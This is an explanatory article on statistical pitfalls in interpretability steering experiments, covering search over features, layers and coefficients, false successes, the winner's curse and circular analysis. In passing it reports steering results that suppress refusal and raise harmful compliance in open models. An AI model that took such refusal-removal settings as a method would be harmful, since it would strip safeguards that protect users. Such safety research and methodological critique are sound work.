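# Researcher degrees of freedom and multiple comparisons in interpretability intervention experiments

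## What is chosen before a successful intervention is reported?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, examine the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its output. They form a hypothesis about some internal part of a model, for example that a certain pattern of numbers stands for flattery. They test it with an intervention, which means changing that part while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers make many choices between forming the hypothesis and publishing the result, and they often make them after seeing what some of the options produce.

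### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these lists as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A researcher can therefore add numbers to the list too, and the later layers will process them along with everything else.

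A single number in the list often has no single meaning. Researchers first studied individual neurons and found that many respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore turned to directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers in the list. A feature is a direction taken to stand for a concept. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to affect how the model expresses it. Researchers usually use interventions to show this causal effect. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may be only one of several structures in the model that do so.

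A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds candidate features without anyone naming them in advance. It converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original:

ĥ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

Each f is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, each z is the strength of the corresponding feature on the current token, and b is a constant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes each f as a row of the SAE's decoder matrix that researchers can interpret as a concept. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

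The number of features, m, can be large. The SAE in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) has 32,768 for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The features are initially unlabeled, so a person or an automated pipeline collects the texts on which a feature is most active and infers a concept from them.

### Three ways to intervene

Steering adds a direction to the activations:

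h → h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for a token at a chosen layer, and v is a direction with the same number of entries, which researchers often scale to unit length. The steering coefficient α is a number that sets how strongly to add v. To steer with an SAE feature, a researcher uses that feature's f as v. A positive α should push the model towards the concept and a negative α away from it. Researchers can also get v in other ways, for example by subtracting the average activations on prompts that lack a behaviour from the average on prompts that show it.

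Ablation removes a component's contribution. For a direction v of length one, researchers can replace the activations h with h − (h·v)v, which sets the amount of v in the activations, measured by h·v, to zero. They can instead set that amount to an average value, because zero may be an unusual state for the model.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activations carry information about the landmark. Researchers use the method to trace circuits, small parts of a network that they claim produce a given behaviour.

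### One steering experiment, choice by choice

Suppose a researcher wants to show that an SAE feature in an 8-billion-parameter model controls flattery. They search the feature labels and find a dozen candidates, with labels such as compliments, praise in reviews and enthusiastic agreement. They steer with several and keep the one that makes the model's output look most like flattery.

Choosing by eye in this way is accepted practice, and some papers describe it openly. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image model, ranked features by their average activation on the 50 image patches where each was strongest. It shortlisted the top 100 for inspection and chose eight to ablate because they were visually interpretable and covered a range of aircraft parts. It then ablated each feature only on its own top 50 patches. This is a sensible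 way to see what a feature does when it is strongly active, but it gives little information about the other features, or about these eight on ordinary images.

Other researchers choose features by a numerical criterion, such as correlation. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used 16 features to steer Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. It took the features with the largest correlations in an earlier paper, which had itself selected features layer by layer. It also kept that paper's coefficients, which run from 0.342 at layer 16 to 1.120 at layer 28. Reusing the coefficients removed one researcher degree of freedom from the new experiment, but all of its results still depend on the earlier search.

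The researcher next chooses the layer and the token positions. Several layers may have an SAE with a plausible flattery feature. At a given layer, they can add the direction at every token, only at the tokens after the user's instruction, or only while the model writes its answer.

The researcher usually chooses the coefficient by trial and error. A small one may have no visible effect and a large one may turn the text into nonsense, so they try a few values and settle on one that produces fluent flattery. They have therefore already read steered outputs when the formal experiment begins.

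The researchers then choose prompts. Earlier steering work used anywhere from 12 to more than 1,000, according to *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods. They must also set the temperature, which controls how the model picks each token. At zero it always takes the most likely token, while at higher temperatures it samples, so the result depends on a random seed. The maximum answer length also matters, because a compliment in the fourth sentence will not count if generation stops after the second.

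The researcher must then choose how to decide whether an answer is flattering. They can count words of praise, ask human raters or use another language model as a judge, and each judge has its own prompt and definition. Judges are also more reliable for some behaviours than for others. Siu and colleagues checked their judge for harmful compliance against human labels and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a set of social behaviours that includes sycophancy, the published figure for their judge averages 0.71.

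The last two choices are when to stop testing and which outputs to print, and papers seldom have a natural place to record either. If the first 50 prompts show a weak effect, the researcher may add 50 more, look for a bug or try the next feature on the list, whereas a strong effect gives them no reason to continue. A paper has room for only a handful of completions out of hundreds, and the most striking ones make the clearest illustration.

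The choices a researcher can make in designing, running, analysing and reporting a study are called researcher degrees of freedom. Most of the options above are defensible, but they cause a problem because there are so many and the researcher can see how some turn out before choosing.

### How quickly the options multiply

Siu and colleagues searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of the way through each model, which gives nine layers for Llama-3.1-8B. For methods that add a direction, they also tried whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3, six of which are non-zero. One such method aimed at one behaviour therefore has 54 settings with a non-zero coefficient in that model. This count assumes a single way of computing the direction and no choice among SAE features.

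Suppose each of the nine layers has an SAE with 32,768 features. There are then 294,912 features to choose from and, with six possible coefficients for each, 1,769,472 combinations. Two options for token position and two for the judge bring the total to just over seven million.

If the researcher with the dozen flattery features can also choose from six coefficients, two token positions, three sets of prompts and two judges, there are 864 possible experiments, and a script can run a good share of them in an afternoon. Circuit research has the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) laid out 18,480 specifications for studying one task in the small model GPT-2.

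These counts overstate the number of independent chances to succeed, because coefficients of 2 and 3 on the same feature will tend to give similar results. They can also understate how many options the researcher considered. A researcher who ranks all 32,768 features by their correlation with flattery and steers with the top ten has run only ten interventions, but has used the data to choose among 32,768 features.

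### The winning settings differ from case to case

The hyperparameter tables in *SteeringSafety* suggest that no single layer and coefficient works everywhere, so researchers have to search for settings rather than adopt them by convention. Siu and colleagues compared five methods. DIM and ACE both compute the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts and then ablate it, DIM to zero and ACE to a baseline level. CAA adds a similar difference, computed from multiple-choice prompts. PCA adds the main axis along which the activations vary. LAT similarly uses differences between random pairs of activations, and adds directions at several layers up to the selected one. The table gives the settings that scored best on validation prompts when the aim was to reduce stereotyped answers.

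| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | layer 11 | layer 16 | layer 20 |
| ACE | layer 15 | layer 14 | layer 12 |
| CAA | layer 7, α = 2 | layer 6, α = −1 | layer 16, α = 1 |
| PCA | layer 9, α = 1 | layer 6, α = 1 | layer 16, α = −3 |
| LAT | layer 7, α = 2 | layer 12, α = −3 | layer 8, α = −1 |

The settings also change with the behaviour. For PCA on Llama-3.1-8B, the best settings were layer 12 with a coefficient of 1 for agreement with toxic statements, layer 14 with a coefficient of 2 for invented facts, and layer 16 with a coefficient of −3 for stereotyping. Siu and colleagues observe little agreement among the methods.

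Some of this variation is probably real, since models differ in depth and may represent different behaviours in different places, but some of it looks like noise. A grid search always returns a best-scoring setting, even when no setting has much effect. When Siu and colleagues used CAA to stop Qwen-2.5-7B from refusing harmful requests, the best setting was layer 11 with a coefficient of 1, which produced compliance on 1.2% of the validation prompts, or about two prompts. The unsteered models already complied with up to 5%. In the table above, CAA and PCA on Gemma-2-2B share a layer and have opposite signs but reached the same validation score of 0.754, as one would expect if neither setting had much effect.

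Side conditions can matter even more than the grid of settings searched. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. With that filter, the best LAT setting for suppressing refusal in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 8 with a coefficient of −1, which worked on 1.2% of validation prompts. Without the filter, the best was layer 14 with a coefficient of 2, which worked on 57.8%. A paper that reported only one of these results could conclude either that LAT fails at the task or that it succeeds more than half the time. Readers can see this dependence because Siu and colleagues report both results, list the selected settings and evaluate them on separate test prompts.

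### Choices that depend on the data

The more comparisons a study could report, the more likely it is that at least one will look impressive by chance. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this multiple-comparisons problem affects honest researchers who run a single analysis, as well as people who run hundreds of experiments and hide the failures.

Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data, φ stands for all the analytic choices and T is the resulting statistic. If the researcher fixes φ beforehand, there is one test and it has its stated error rate. If the researcher tries many versions of φ and reports the best, that is fishing, a well-known problem. Gelman and Loken are concerned with a less obvious case, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher computes only one test but would have computed a different one if the data had been different.

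A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. If different data would have led to another analysis that could also have counted as a success, the chance of a false success has to include both analyses. The researcher sees only one dataset, in which each choice seems to follow naturally from the theory. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether political context affects how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths test. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context.

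The same thing can happen in the flattery experiment. Suppose the steered model gushes over users' poems but answers factual questions as before. The researcher reasons that flattery is about creative work, drops the factual questions and runs one comparison on the poems. If the model had instead praised users for their factual questions but not for their poems, dropping the poems would have seemed just as natural.

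*SteeringSafety* reports a choice of measure that depended on the data. Siu and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers by looking for a valid option in the text. On a dataset of political opinions, steered versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave no valid option about two-thirds of the time. For that dataset alone, the researchers switched to comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options. They disclose and explain the change, and it is hard to fault, but they might well have kept the original measure if the model had given more valid answers.

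According to Gelman and Loken, a researcher can't rely on a p-value while also holding that a paper should report what the data showed and that a different result would have made a different paper. They have some sympathy with this view, but say that a researcher who holds it has to argue for the finding on other grounds.

They also concede that multiplicity does little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. Some steering results meet these conditions. DIM raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful validation prompts from under 5% to about 80%, and searching over nine layers would not produce an increase that large from noise. Multiplicity is a greater concern for results such as the bias interventions in the same benchmark, where even successful methods closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

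### Exploring and confirming

Searching is still legitimate. An SAE is a tool for exploration, and nobody could guess which of 32,768 unlabelled directions to test without looking at the data. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time, but they object to presenting a hypothesis found by searching as though it had passed a test.

Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest running a second experiment under a fixed protocol. They describe a case in which the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large and statistically significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Before publishing, the psychologists gathered a large new sample and repeated the study with every decision made in advance. If the original estimate was right, the repeat had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance,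 but its p-value was 0.59.

Researchers who found the flattery feature this way could accurately report something like "We steered with twelve features at six strengths, and this one produced the most flattering answers on the prompts we used to choose it." That result is a useful lead for other researchers. But the claim "This feature controls flattery" also applies to prompts nobody has tried yet, so the search that found the feature has not tested it.

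## How does picking the best of many tries create a false success?

A researcher who tries enough interventions will probably find one that seems to work, even if none of them does. The apparent effect of the best result depends mainly on the number of tries and the noise in each, so the researcher can estimate in advance what chance alone will produce.

### A thousand features that do nothing

Suppose a model flatters the user on 10% of prompts without steering. A researcher writes 20 prompts and steers with each of 1,000 SAE features at five coefficients. That makes 5,000 tries, each with 20 answers to score. Suppose also that no feature affects how often the model flatters, so every answer in every try has a 10% chance of being flattering. The flattering answers still fall on different prompts from one try to the next, because steering changes the wording and the model samples its tokens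 at random.

An average try therefore produces two flattering answers out of 20. The researcher decides to count a try as a success if it produces six or more, three times the unsteered rate. The chance that a useless try produces exactly k flattering answers is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. Adding this up for every k from 6 to 20 gives about 1.1%. For one feature named in advance, six flattering answers would be fair evidence of an effect. With 5,000 tries, though, the researcher should expect about 56 successes.

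| Flattering answers out of 20 | Chance in one useless try | Expected number among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 216 |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 56 |
| 7 or more | 0.24% | 12 |
| 8 or more | 0.04% | 2 |
| 9 or more | 0.006% | 0.3 |

About two of the tries produce 8 flattering answers out of 20, or 40%. A researcher who reports only one of these tries can truthfully write that steering with this feature raised flattery from the 10% baseline to 40%. An ordinary significance test on that result gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The researcher can also print eight flattering answers that the model really wrote.

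A plausible label on the winning feature adds little reassurance. If one feature in 20 has a label that sounds related to praise, about three of the 56 successes will have such a label, and the researcher will find those three the most interesting. Restricting the search to such features beforehand would help more, because it would cut the number of tries from 5,000 to 250, but chance would still produce about three successes.

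### How the risk grows with the number of tries

Let a be the chance that one useless try passes the researcher's threshold, and K the number of tries. If every try is useless, the expected number of false successes is

K × a

and, if the tries are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ᴷ

This second quantity is the family-wise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis (Mandl, 2025, *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom in applications, methodological research, and teaching*). Mandl applies it to analytic choices as well as separate hypotheses, so K counts the ways a researcher could have analysed the same data.

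Picking the best of K tries can create a false success even when K is below 1,000, and researchers run large enough searches in ordinary work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) swept across the layers and steered at the block of five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect on its training transcripts. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) studies ways to choose a steering layer with less computation than a full sweep, which takes 110 steered runs. The table applies the threshold of 6 out of 20 to that sweep and to several other searches.

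| Search | Tries | Expected false successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature named in advance | 1 | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| A small exploratory search | 10 | 0.1 | 11% |
| The 54 layer-and-coefficient settings for one method in *SteeringSafety* | 54 | 0.6 | 46% |
| The full sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More* | 110 | 1.2 | 71% |
| The flattery experiment with a dozen candidate features | 864 | 10 | 99.99% |
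| 1,000 features at five coefficients | 5,000 | 56 | almost 100% |

The table treats the tries as independent and gives each one only 20 prompts, so it doesn't estimate the error rate of the studies it mentions. It does show that fewer tries make a false success less likely. *Sweep Less, Steer More* also tested a shortcut that ranks the layers first and steers only at the top three, which takes 15 runs. This recovered a median of 90% to 100% of the improvement at the best layer, depending on how the researchers computed the direction. With 15 useless tries, the chance of a false success is about 16%.

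A third formula describes how large the best result will be. If each result has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the largest of K useless results will exceed the true value by roughly

σ√(2 ln K)

For 5,000 tries, the formula puts the best result about 4.1σ above the mean. A count out of 20 at a 10% rate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 1.34 answers, so the predicted best result is about 7.5. The true average best result is slightly above 8. The formula overestimates the maximum for normal noise, but counts of a rare behaviour have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and here the longer tail has the larger effect.

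Because of the logarithm, the best result grows slowly as the search expands. Going from 5,000 tries to the seven million combinations of layer, feature and other settings counted earlier raises it only from 4.1σ to 5.6σ. The number of prompts matters more, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. With 20 prompts, σ is 6.7 percentage points, and the formula gives a flattery rate of 38% for the best of 5,000 useless tries. That rate falls to about 19% with 200 prompts and about 13% with 2,000.

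Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured both patterns in ordinary machine learning, using 2,047 tabular datasets. Roth scored classifiers by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and measured how much choosing the best score over several random seeds inflated the result. For random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, the inflation rose from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.016 with ten and 0.026 with 100. In a separate experiment on dataset size, choosing the best of ten seeds inflated the score by 0.137 with 50 rows and by 0.056 with 1,000. In a smaller group of large datasets, the inflation with 10,000 rows was 0.005.

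These formulas assume that the researcher fixes the list of tries beforehand. A researcher who sees a promising result, adjusts the coefficient and then combines the feature with the runner-up is instead using the data to design each new try. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the theoretical difference for k models on n test examples. If researchers choose the models without looking at the test data, the largest error is of the order of √(log k / n). A simple strategy that uses earlier results can raise it to √(k / n), which is nearly five times as large for 100 models. Results on popular benchmarks have been much more reliable than that worst case implies, and one explanation in the paper is that researchers tend to test similar models.

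### Tries that resemble one another

The tries in a steering search are similar to one another too. Some use neighbouring coefficients on the same feature, and others may use different features that point in nearly the same direction. All 5,000 tries share the same 20 prompts, which may be unusually good or bad at drawing out flattery.

When every try uses the same prompts, the choice of prompts can greatly change how many tries reach six. If the unsteered model happens to flatter 15% of the time on the researcher's 20 prompts, the expected number rises from 56 to about 340, while a rate of 5% lowers it to about two. The researcher can check the rate by running the unsteered model on the same prompts, but each run gives only 20 answers, so telling 15% from 10% would take many runs.

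Correlation between tries doesn't change the expected number of false successes if each try's chance of success stays the same, but it makes them cluster. A search of 5,000 closely related tries might produce none or several hundred, and the chance of at least one is lower than it would be for independent tries. Neighbouring successes can also look like independent confirmation. If a feature works at coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, a researcher may count three results in its favour when all three come from the same lucky prompts.

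Geneticists often have to test thousands of correlated gene variants, and they summarise the correlation as an effective number of tests. One formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* is

k_eff = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ) / k)

Here k is the actual number of tests, and Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. The eigenvalues measure how much of the variation the tests share. If the tests are independent, every eigenvalue is 1, so the variance is 0 and k_eff equals k. If they are perfectly correlated, the variance is k and k_eff is 1.

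In the flattery example, suppose each feature's results at any two of the five coefficients have a correlation of 0.8. The five then count as about 2.4 tests under the formula, so 1,000 independent features give about 2,400 tests instead of 5,000. The researcher is still almost certain to find a false success. A false success would be likely even if the dependence were much stronger. If all five coefficients always gave the same result, and the features came in groups of ten that behaved identically, there would be only 100 independent tries, and the chance of at least one false success would still be 68%.

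Correlation between tests can reduce the effective number of independent tests only modestly. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* ran 262,684 correlated tests of gene variants against four blood-fat measurements and estimated that they were equivalent to 185,719 independent ones. Mania and colleagues studied 66 image classifiers and found that pairs were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Accounting for this similarity let researchers test roughly four times as many models on the same images with the same guarantee.

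In Roth's experiments, similarity had a larger effect. Choosing among 11 algorithms inflated the score by 0.013, the same as choosing among five, which Roth attributes to the algorithms' highly correlated errors. Steering searches probably lie between these cases, with strong correlation across coefficients and much weaker correlation across unrelated features. A researcher can measure this correlation from the search results only if they keep the failed tries.

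### The winner's curse

Selection also exaggerates effects that are real. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study this problem, known as the winner's curse, in experiments where a company or government tries several treatments and adopts the best. For two treatments with true averages μ₁ and μ₂ and estimates μ̂₁ and μ̂₂, they show that

E[max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂)

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the experiment. Each estimate may be correct on average, but the larger of the two tends to be too high, because a treatment is more likely to win when its noise happens to be positive.

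Suppose one feature in the flattery search really doubles the rate, from 10% to 20%. On 20 prompts it will average four flattering answers, so it usually misses the threshold of six. It reaches the threshold about one time in five, and when it does, its measured rate averages 33%. The researcher has then found a real effect but reports an average increase of 23 points when the true increase is 10. Raising the threshold to eight would remove most of the useless features but make the exaggeration worse, because this feature would pass only 3% of the time, with an average measured rate of 42%.

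In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) screened 29 conditions and found one steering direction that improved the model's score by 6.4 percentage points in a run with a single random seed. The improvement shrank when they repeated the test with more seeds.

| Seeds | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 |

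The unsteered model's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. If the steered scores varied as much and no condition had any effect, the best of 29 would still beat the average by about 4.9 points, and noise in the unsteered comparison run could add to that. So the first result was not much better than chance would produce. With ten seeds, the estimate is still positive, but its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The direction may have a small benefit, about a third as large as it first appeared.

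The gain from a second setting in the same experiments fell from 3.4 points at three seeds to 2.3 at ten. The first figure was already an average over three seeds rather than a single run, so luck could inflate it less. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also repeated another direction's ten-seed test from scratch, and its gain fell from 2.0 points to 1.6. A fresh repeat is more informative than adding seeds to the original run, because added seeds are averaged with the lucky first result.

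The winner's curse can overstate an option's effect even when the researcher has chosen the best option. Berman and colleagues distinguish this overstatement from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. In the search through 1,000 useless features, regret is zero because all the features are equally good, but the overstatement is about 30 points.

### Circular analysis

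The flattery search uses the same 20 prompts to choose the feature and to show that it works. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping, and argued about it publicly in 2009. Their field had a similar problem of scale. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, separately in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of the brain called voxels. Researchers typically picked out the voxels that showed an effect and then analysed those in more detail.

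Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many papers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a measure of personality or emotion. They calculated that, because both kinds of measurement are noisy, even a perfect underlying relationship should usually give an observed correlation of no more than about 0.75. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had obtained their figures, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with that measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

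Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels in which every number was random noise. They kept the voxels that correlated with a fake personality score at p < 0.01. With ten people, a voxel needs a correlation of more than about 0.7 to pass, so the average over the selected voxels was bound to be high. The selected voxels also produced a tidy scatterplot with no obvious outliers.

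"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" compares the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, and selects the stocks that followed the temperature most closely. The correlation for those stocks was −0.87, but it would be no use to an investor, because the selection had picked out coincidences from those ten days.

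In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues found the same problem in brain imaging. Of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion might be small or might not affect the main claim.

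One of their demonstrations used scans of people looking at pictures while doing one of two tasks. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, then split the data into training and test halves. A classifier appeared to identify both the task a person was doing and the kind of object they were seeing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had made a false result for the task look the same as a real but exaggerated result for the kind of object.

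Other neuroscientists disputed parts of this criticism. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argues that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single test, and that the numbers reported afterwards only describe what it found. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a correlation exists, if the test's threshold is strict enough for the number of voxels. But it doesn't make the reported correlation a fair estimate of the effect's size, and readers are likely to take it as one. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agrees that the correlations were grossly inflated but blames small samples combined with strict thresholds. The flattery example has the same problem, because a real effect tested on only 20 prompts needs a good deal of luck to pass a strict threshold.

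A valid first test doesn't make later comparisons on the same data valid. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to two conditions, A and B, and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a proper correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The second comparison was falsely significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels whose noise favoured A were more likely to be selected.

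This matters for steering because papers often claim that an intervention is specific as well as effective. Suppose a researcher selects the feature that produced the most flattering answers when steered, then checks whether those same answers contain more jokes. Selection inflates the flattery count but not the joke count, so the feature will seem specific to flattery even if it does nothing. Vul and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study of jealousy with this pattern. Activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and another region showed the reverse. The researchers had chosen each region because its activity correlated with jealousy in the sex that showed the effect.

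Researchers can introduce the same circularity when they choose things other than the feature. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, another reply to Vul and colleagues, points out that psychologists also select stimuli, task settings and treatment levels that favour an effect. In a steering experiment, these correspond to prompts, layers and coefficients. A researcher who fixes the feature in advance but tunes the coefficient on the reported prompts still uses the same prompts to choose the intervention and to measure its effect.

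Some interpretability researchers already choose features on one set of data and evaluate them on another. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts to choose candidate features and a separate 1,755 for every estimate of what those features do. They also label their opening illustration as post hoc because they set the rule for choosing it after the main analyses.

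### When selection does little harm

A large enough effect can remain convincing even after a very broad search. Suppose one of the 5,000 tries produced flattery on 12 of the 20 prompts. If every feature were useless, about one in 3,400 searches of that size would produce such a result. A search through seven million independent combinations would produce one about a third of the time, so 12 out of 20 would no longer be convincing. But 18 out of 20 would be, because the chance of getting even one result that good from seven million useless combinations is about one in a billion.

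The winner's curse also shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. With two equally good options and independent noise of σ in each estimate, the winner's score is too high by 0.56σ on average. If one option is truly better by 3σ, the average overstatement falls to 0.06σ, because the better option nearly always wins, even without favorable noise. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate performed best when differences between treatments were large. When treatments were similar, it was better to choose the winner on one part of the data and estimate its effect on another.

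More data has the same effect as a bigger difference, because both increase the gap relative to the noise. Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could test 257,397 image classifiers on the 50,000 images of a standard benchmark and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of its true value. This assumes that nobody used the test results to design the classifiers.

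Selection can also produce a real improvement if some options are truly better than others. With 10,000 rows of data, when Roth used the test data to choose the best of several model configurations, the score was still 0.039 higher than for a random configuration, while the gain from choosing among random seeds had almost vanished. Roth attributes the remaining gain to real differences between the configurations. Siu and colleagues searched over layers to get the large rise in harmful compliance they reported. Their search probably brought a real improvement too, and it could have inflated the result by only a few points.

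## What counts as a false discovery when every intervention changes the model?

Real interventions seldom have exactly zero effect, although in the example of 1,000 useless features we assumed that steering with a useless feature doesn't change the rate of flattery at all. Adding a sizeable direction to the activations changes the input to every later layer, so the model's next-token probabilities change, and usually its wording does too. With a fixed prompt and a temperature of zero, the model gives the same steered answer every time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, so the researcher needs no significance test to establish that it differs from the unsteered answer.

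The usual null hypothesis, that the intervention has no effect, is therefore almost certainly false before the experiment begins. With enough prompts, a researcher can reject it for nearly any direction. If an arbitrary direction moves the flattery rate from 10% to 11%, an experiment with 15,000 prompts in each condition has about an 80% chance of producing p < 0.05. A researcher who rejects this null hypothesis is almost never making a false discovery, but could make one by concluding that a feature controls flattery.

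Chance still enters the experiment in several places. The researcher's prompts are a sample of those that users might write. Sampled text varies with the seed, and a judge may score the same answer differently on a second run. Researchers can also add randomness deliberately, by comparing the real directions or networks with random ones. These sources of randomness lead to three usable null hypotheses.

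| Null hypothesis | What varies at random | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No average effect over a population of prompts | Prompts, sampled text | The intervention shifts the behaviour on average for prompts of this kind |
| No more effect than a random direction of equal size | Directions | The effect depends on where the direction points as well as on the size of the push |
| No more effect than the same pipeline finds in a network with random weights | Networks | The result depends on something the model learned in training |

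### No average effect across prompts

Let Yᵥ(x) be the score of the model's answer to prompt x when the researcher steers with direction v, and Y₀(x) the score without steering. The average effect is

τ = E[Yᵥ(x) − Y₀(x)]

where E is the average over all the prompts of interest and over any random sampling of tokens. The null hypothesis is τ = 0. To test it, the researcher runs each sampled prompt with and without steering and records the difference. In a sign-flip test, a computer then reverses the signs of these differences at random, many thousands of times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign.

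In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this test on stories by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. They wanted to change the share of social events, meaning events that alter the relationships between characters. They took their direction from a probe, a simple classifier that here uses activations to predict whether the next event will be social. They generated 100 stories in each condition, with matching random seeds. At the second-highest of six strengths, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points.

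They also steered with one random direction, at right angles to the first. It lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at that strength (p = 0.007) and by 7.8 points at the highest (p = 0.004). These results may be repeatable. They would become a false discovery only if someone described the random direction as the model's representation of social events, and testing the first null hypothesis does not rule out that mistake.

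Using the random direction as the baseline, instead of no steering, shrinks the 24.4-point fall to 17.8 points and increases the 17.1-point rise to 23.7. If a measure falls whenever the text is disturbed, comparing against no steering makes steering away from a behaviour look easier than it is.

Rejecting this null doesn't show that the intervention has an effect on prompts outside the population the researcher sampled. Every story in this experiment came from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so the population is the set of stories that OLMo might write in reply to it. The average effect τ may also be close to zero when a feature has substantial effects that cancel out, for example if it makes a model's replies more effusive about poems and more curt about code.

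### Building a null distribution from random directions

To test the second null hypothesis, the researcher draws many random directions and scales them to the same length as the favoured one. They then steer with each on the same prompts and compute the same statistic each time. The results form an empirical null distribution, which gives the spread of effects to expect from a push of that size in an arbitrary direction. With B random directions,

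p = (1 + number of random directions with an effect at least as large) / (1 + B)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the favoured direction as one of the draws. If it is no different from the others, it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 directions, so p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends the same formula for comparisons with random networks, notes that this guarantee holds for any B. But B limits how small p can be, with a minimum of 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100.

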